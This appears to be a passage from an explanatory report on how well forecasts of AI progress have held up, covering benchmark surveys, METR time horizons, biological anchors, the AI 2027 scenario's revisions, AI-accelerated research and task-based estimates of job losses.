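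The result leaves open whether short-range skill helps over long ranges. The institute compared people's accuracy with their opinions about 2100, not with what will happen then, and the better forecasters could still turn out to be right. Luck could also hide a real link between accuracy and opinion. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy scores reflects lasting skill. The measured correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and chance alone can produce a correlation that size in a group of 169 people.

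### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a site that follows AI progress. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey did. The table shows the median forecasts, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Two starting scores are ranges because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was still open.

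| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
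| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were generally good. People overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench, partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. The overall figure was accurate because it combined forecasts from people who had not seen the news with forecasts from people who overreacted to it.

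Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. An average of 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, compared with only 58% for revenue. The benchmark figure suggests that these respondents had a reasonable sense of their own uncertainty on those questions.

Revenue is a rough measure of adoption, and even forecasters who expected rapid AI progress greatly underestimated how fast it would grow. The starting figure that AI Digest gave them was partly out of date, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true rate, as the bolder forecasters might have done, gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. This case does not fit the common belief that AI enthusiasts forecast capability well but overestimate its use, although revenue does not measure job losses.

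The median forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models were about as accurate as always answering 50%, with an average Brier score of 0.26. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating for the models' cyber abilities, 65% for their autonomy and 30% for their usefulness in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Three ratings from one company are a small sample, though, and they depend on the company's decisions as well as its technology.

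Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later, so short-range accuracy again could not settle a longer-range dispute. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research that year, tends to see rising benchmark scores as progress toward HLMI. Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, thinks the scores are a much poorer guide to it.

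The AI Futures Project has also checked its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, and AI was speeding up AI research by less than predicted. The scenario's later, more dramatic events depend on that speedup, so this miss matters more than the good revenue forecast.

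### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the AI Digest survey. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed her answers and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, expecting about $17 billion when the actual figure was $30 billion. For each of five areas, she then named a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance.

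Cotra graded her predictions in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple story-based game from a one-paragraph request. Nobody had clearly shown that it could plan a child's birthday party or make a coherent four-minute film. Among the harder tasks, AI was far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. But AI systems had proved so many new theorems that Cotra thought they had met, at least "in spirit", her mathematics target of a paper good enough for a top journal. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

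Checking the predictions in August makes a forecaster look more cautious than a final count might, because a prediction that AI won't do something by the end of the year can fail at any time, while a prediction that it will can't fail until December 31. Cotra also graded her own predictions, with help from AI models. Still, she had been too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025, and lowering her 2026 forecasts to correct for that would have made them worse.

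Cotra did not think these results should automatically raise her 10% estimate for a much larger milestone, the near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI too. Most scored forecasts have the same problem. Each question needs a clear rule for settling it, but many jobs consist largely of work that is hard to specify.

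LEAP's forecasters were too cautious about a measured trend. In April and May 2026, they forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and came within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

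The experts' forecast for December was close to a simple extrapolation. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months takes about 1.2 doublings (log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.2), or one doubling about every seven months, the same pace as from 2019 to 2025. But the median expert saw an even chance that AI would reach eight hours only by 2030, which allows three or four years for another 1.2 doublings. Together, the two forecasts imply that progress would continue at its old pace until December and then slow to a quarter of that pace or less. Superforecasters, who gave 2028, expected a milder slowdown. Progress may well slow, but the first result after these forecasts pointed to faster progress.

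### The Millennium Prize Problems

One of LEAP's mathematics forecasts may score well even though AI did what most panelists thought unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September of that year, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

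On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the second problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a version of the proof that a computer can check. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

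AI had solved one problem and helped to solve another within 15 months of the forecasts. Yet the question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. A proof published in late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so a 10% forecast for 2027 will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01.

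Mayland, who works on LEAP, noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Even the 2030 question is still open, because the Clay Institute took more than seven years to recognize the first solution. Five mathematicians would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. For the Riemann hypothesis, they would have to weigh Alpöge's part against Claude's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

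The panel's numbers therefore combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about an institution's rules. The panelists' written reasons are easier to judge. Many who gave low probabilities argued that solving these problems would take deep new ideas that current AI could not produce. One expert wrote that AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all." Events over the following year contradicted that view. Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. He was nearly right about the date, but a rival company solved the problem.

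Inside information did not guarantee a good forecast either. OpenAI set its system to work on the six remaining Millennium Prize problems in September 2026 and says it solved the Navier-Stokes problem. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast for an AI system to solve one on its own and have a journal publish the proof was December 2035. Only 17 people had contributed, and this forecast too depends on how long publication takes.

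### How AGI dates moved in 2025

No AGI forecast has resolved, but changes in the predicted dates give some idea of how precise the forecasts are. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, a delay of 28 months. In February 2026, many experts brought their dates forward again.

Each change followed new evidence about AI progress. In late 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, raised hopes that skill at mathematics and programming would carry over to everyday tasks. But during 2025 these models turned out to be still poor at jobs such as booking a flight. Analysts also found that much of the improvement came from letting models think for longer, and extending that time further is expensive. In early 2026, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved much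 better at long programming tasks, and expectations changed again.

AI improved steadily while opinion about it shifted more. Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks showed no slowdown in 2025, when the expected date was moving later. 80,000 Hours thinks opinion probably shifted too far in both directions.

A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI will push the predicted date back 12 months for each year that passes without it. New information or a change of mood must explain the other 16 months or so of the 28-month delay.

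Revisions of this size set a minimum for the uncertainty in a sensible forecast. If a forecaster makes the best use of the available information, the variance of the date today equals the expected variance after the next year's news plus the variance of the revision that news will cause. If news typically moves the expected date by 16 months a year, five years of independent revisions have a standard deviation of √5 × 16, or about 36 months. The forecast's standard deviation should be higher still, because some uncertainty would remain after the five years. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2033 with a standard deviation of only one year is therefore too confident. This is a rough calculation based on a single year, but it shows that the month in a forecast such as "November 2033" means very little.

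### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now rival some of the best human forecasters over short ranges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test of live forecasting questions. One system ranked above them on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The lack of a statistical difference does not prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, however. The institute also last collected superforecasters' answers for the test in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions.

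Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that this comparison is unfair to people. It points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams that discuss and update do better. It also argues that some questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mainly require looking up data. AI systems may also be copying the market. In an earlier test, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had access to.

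Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objections about teamwork and copying are serious. Its counterexample is weaker. Before the US central bank cut interest rates in September 2025, superforecasters gave the cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. A 92% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.006, so being certain improved their score very little. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* provide better evidence. They cover a 2026 tournament where professional forecasters answered some of the same questions as AI systems. The systems did not see the professionals' answers, and the professionals still did better.

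The best AI systems seem to forecast about as well as a superforecaster working alone on some short-range questions, but probably not as well as a good human team. For little money, they could forecast hundreds of events in the coming months, including early signs of job losses.

### From months to decades

Neither people nor AI systems can rely on short-range forecasting methods for 2050. Someone forecasting next month's interest rate can start from market prices and recent statements by officials, and will soon find out whether the forecast was right. There is no market price for the number of office jobs in 2050, and a forecaster could retire before learning the result. AI systems learn mainly from records of the past, so they, like human forecasters, have few comparable events to draw on.

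Small errors in a predicted growth rate also compound over time. If a forecaster expects an AI ability to double every seven months but it actually doubles every five, the true figure after one year is about 1.6 times the forecast, an error that might still earn a respectable score. After ten years, if both rates continued, it would be more than 100 times the forecast. The rates are unlikely to hold for that long, so a long-range forecaster also has to judge when growth will slow, a skill that a one-year test hardly measures.

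Tetlock and colleagues found that expertise helped with 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of borders. Nobody knows whether forecasting AI's effect on jobs will be more like forecasting proliferation or borders.

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Others cover labor force participation in rich countries and software and information services' share of the American economy, so they will test forecasts of AI's wider effects as well as its abilities. These forecasts look only eight years ahead, which is still too short to count as long-range.

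## Extrapolated trends and models of AI progress

LEAP's software forecasts used METR's time horizon, which many people also extrapolate to predict when AI will do most computer work. In the retrospective studies, extrapolating a measured trend worked better than asking experts, though the comparison was weak. Some forecasters combine several trends in a model. Two well-known examples, biological anchors and the model behind *AI 2027*, are now old enough to be partly checked against what has happened.

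### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four hours counts as two hours long. An AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task. Such a curve can take the form

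*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. It does not mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

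### From 27 hours to a working month

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

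A working month is about 167 hours, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, that is about 9.5 months, which gives September 2027. If each takes seven months, it is about 18 months, which gives roughly June 2028. The two dates for a working year are further apart, at about October 2028 and July 2030.

An error in the starting time horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date when AI reaches a horizon of one working month by about four months at the faster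 pace and eight at the slower one.

The doubling time is hard to measure when the tasks become too easy. Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

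METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's first forecast. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the February estimate of 12 hours would have grown to about 70 hours by November. The shortfall equals about five months of progress at that pace. However, METR had added longer and harder tasks by November, so its two estimates are not strictly comparable, and the February estimate may have been too high.

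The same proportional increase in task length can raise difficulty by very different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth in time horizons required little improvement in ability, and forecasters can't count on finding another range of task lengths where difficulty hardly rises.

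Cotra points out that one person has to do a one-hour debugging task from start to finish, while a team can usually split a month-long project into parts. If AI could reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some systems might manage longer projects while others carried out the parts, even if the length of task AI can do grew no further. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

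### What the measure leaves out

METR gives three reasons that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so an employee who knows the project would need much less time. The tasks are mostly software work. They also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, unlike much of the work people do.

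Time horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from different levels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. A field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind. If that field improves as fast as software, it lags by two years at the recent pace and almost four at the older one.

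AI may improve more slowly on tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, but the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

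A 50% success rate would also be useless in many jobs. If *k* is 1 in the formula above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of it. A system with a 27-hour horizon could then do tasks of about seven hours with 80% reliability, but only 16-minute tasks with 99% reliability. These figures are illustrative, because METR has too few short tasks to measure the 99% horizon accurately.

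In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the extrapolated horizon at 80% reliability was 33 times the one implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times the one implied by Google's. He also found that the horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long. He estimated that OpenAI's real 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes.

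That gap is probably an overestimate, because staff sometimes give AI vague or impossible requests, and an 80% threshold is very sensitive to them. If 15% of requests are impossible, a system has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it has to complete all the rest. METR's tasks are free of most such problems. The gap is smaller at a 50% threshold. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. A tenfold gap is still 3.3 doublings, or a year at METR's current pace.

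### Biological anchors

For several years the most influential long-range model of AI was biological anchors, which Cotra developed at Open Philanthropy and released in 2020. It estimates when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI. That happens in the first year in which

*S* × *H* ≥ *C* / *A*

Here *S* is the most anyone will spend on training one system, *H* is the number of calculations a dollar buys, *C* is the number of calculations training would have needed with 2020 methods, and *A* is the improvement in methods since then.

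The biological part is *C*. If a human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second, it does about 10^24 in its first 32 years (10^9 seconds). That is a low estimate of the computation needed to learn what an adult knows. The high estimate, about 10^41, counts the calculations done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network that runs on about as much computing power as a brain. This produced an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

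Cotra's assumption about hardware has held up well. The computing power a dollar buys has continued to double roughly every two and a half years. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Outside estimates for that year are several hundred million dollars, so the spending assumption was a little high but within the right order of magnitude.

The assumption about methods was much too cautious. Cotra expected the computing power needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of about 5, while halving every eight months cuts it by about 500. A hundredfold error would be serious in most models, but it is small relative to the range of *C*, which alone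 spans 17 orders of magnitude. In 2022 Cotra moved the date to about 2040.

No one can check *C* until transformative AI exists. Developers had passed 10^24 calculations by 2023 without creating it, which rules out the lowest estimate in its simplest form, though Cotra had given that estimate little weight. The model was most useful for showing which assumptions the date depended on. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams challenge the assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with events, as researchers already do with climate models.

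### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one possible future in which AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and soon far surpasses people. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on trends, war games and expert comments. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, then discarded that draft and wrote it again. The scenario has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they keep racing.

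*AI 2027* used its writers' single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers took 2027 as the date the writers considered an even bet. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think that AI will probably take longer. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline had been close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

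The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions for 2025. It expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Across all the measures it could quantify, the project estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%.

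The project also admitted a mistake in a graph published with the scenario. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph. Progress was therefore either on schedule or a third slower than forecast, depending on which curve is used.

The forecast dates have since moved later, during 2025, and then earlier, in 2026. The main milestone is now the "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. Most of the reasons were new measurements, but Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from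 three years to one, after being impressed by one model. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August, progress looked closer to the scenario's predicted pace, at 70–90% of it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the following dates for the automated coder, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

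| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people share a model and much of their evidence, yet Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 90% dates are forty years apart, so their forecasts evidently depend a great deal on judgment.

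One problem is that the forecast date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The original model allowed for growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months, even infinitely many doublings take only *d*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*d* months. With *d* at four months, the time horizon becomes infinite in 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one week. The physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in 2025 because the assumed shape largely fixed the date in advance. Lifland and colleagues accept that people disagree strongly about the curve and that the choice can produce vastly different dates. They are also unsure which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

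They have therefore added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo puts it at 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, and thinks the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Rising from 2 to 20 takes log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.2 doublings of that excess, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If uplift in August was 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in one experiment, the date moves to about May 2029.

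The growth rate is less certain. It comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial of early-2025 tools, METR found that programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. METR thinks its more recent figures are too low, because people who expect AI to help them are reluctant to join an experiment that might not let them use it.

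### Breaks in the trend

Extrapolations fail when trends change, and progress on one important measure of AI appears to have sped up in early 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct next piece of text had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by 17% a year.

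In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that the faster progress came from catching up on delayed research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw writes, and then released a model that combined two years of delayed research. Progress would look slow during the delay and fast during the recovery, even if the underlying rate had never changed. If loss is still falling at the new rate in late 2027, when the backlog should have run out, catching up can't be the main cause.

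Loss broke from its trend, but two broader capability indices did not. METR researchers have suggested that this might be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lower loss therefore can't be converted directly into a longer time horizon, let alone into an effect on jobs.

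An earlier break in the trend came around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that three out of four capability measures had accelerated. All three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easier to use because a computer can check the answers. A forecast that extended the pre-2024 trend would have underestimated progress in programming, but there is much less evidence that it would have been wrong about other work, such as management.

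### AI that speeds up AI research

The break from past trends that forecasters argue about most would come from AI doing the research that produces better AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that this feedback would triple the pace of AI progress by 2029.

METR has since estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than a tripling, at a single company, but the superforecasters' 8% estimate now looks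 low.

Outsiders can't properly check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also found much of that evidence open to several interpretations.

The *AI 2027* group changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect AI good enough in 2027 that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before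 2028.

This group overestimated the speed of progress in 2025, and its August model then underestimated AI's contribution to research in 2026. These errors in both directions are a reason for caution about its precise dates. The group supports the new forecast with several calculations, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But these rely heavily on METR's estimate and on other information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent calculations would be.

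The doubling also has a rival explanation. In a recent comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic may have gained the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning about a year later. If so, the pace should stay at the new rate instead of continuing to rise. METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but so much of it is redacted that readers can't rule out this explanation from the public record.

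Even if METR is right, faster research does not guarantee that AI progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The process accelerates only if each improvement leads to the next one sooner. It slows if good ideas get harder to find or experiments have to wait for computer chips. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a chip shortage would prevent almost any acceleration, but chips could still become the limit later.

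Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research are starting to appear. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned researchers to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result is more trustworthy than a survey of employees, but it covers one well-defined task and does not measure the skill of choosing which tasks are worth doing. METR (2026) evaluated the stronger Mythos 5.2 in September and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain.

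### How far a trend can be trusted

Extrapolating AI capability works best over a few doublings and for the kind of task that produced the trend. Predicting when AI will complete month-long software tasks from its performance on 27-hour ones meets both conditions reasonably well. The two doubling times give dates nine months apart, and a planner can prepare for both dates.

The method gives absurd results over decades. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would double about 41 times by the end of 2050 and reach tens of billions of working years. A forecaster can still argue that AI will pass every useful threshold long before then, but the curve can't show whether growth will level off first.

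Growth in some of the inputs to AI progress will certainly have to slow. The computing power used for training grows four- to sixfold a year. Better hardware per dollar supplies a factor of only about 1.3, so higher spending and longer training runs have to supply the remaining factor of 3 to 4.5. If spending alone supplied it, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $300 billion, about 1% of US output, in four or five years. Better methods could make up for slower growth in spending, as they have before, but no one has a reliable trend for how long methods will keep improving.

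Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners choose triggers in advance, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would drop the assumption that advanced AI is far away. This lets them use the trend without relying on the exact date it predicts.

None of these curves gives a date for job losses. The automated coder milestone is the point at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but the company could keep both, and it would have no reason to dismiss engineers who still add more value than they cost. AI that outperforms a team of researchers who are not allowed to use AI would not necessarily displace researchers either, since in practice they would use it.

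A month-long time horizon in September 2027 would therefore show that AI can complete about half of a set of month-long, clearly specified software tasks. To forecast employment in 2035 from that result, a forecaster would also need to know how much of each job consists of such tasks, how much mistakes cost, how quickly employers reorganize, and whether cheaper software leads customers to order more of it. Asking workers to rate AI on their own tasks comes closer to measuring the first of these but doesn't address the others.

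## Job-loss forecasts built from lists of tasks

Most forecasters estimate AI's effect on jobs by starting with a list of what people do at work. The usual list is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about a thousand occupations into tasks and rates the skills each occupation needs. The forecaster decides which entries machines could handle, then counts the people who do that work. Estimates of the share of American jobs at risk made this way have ranged from 9% to 47%, though the lowest and highest use some of the same expert judgments.

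### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The higher figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne. With help from machine learning researchers at a workshop, they labeled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each occupation's O\*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task and a 0 otherwise. Accountants, cashiers and taxi drivers got a 1, while surgeons, plumbers and childcare workers got a 0.

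A statistical classifier then extended these labels to 702 occupations, covering 97% of American jobs. It used nine O\*NET ratings that Frey and Osborne took as signs of what machines still did badly. Three concern handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity, and four concern dealing with people, such as negotiation and caring for others. From these ratings the classifier computes a score *f* for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

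*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

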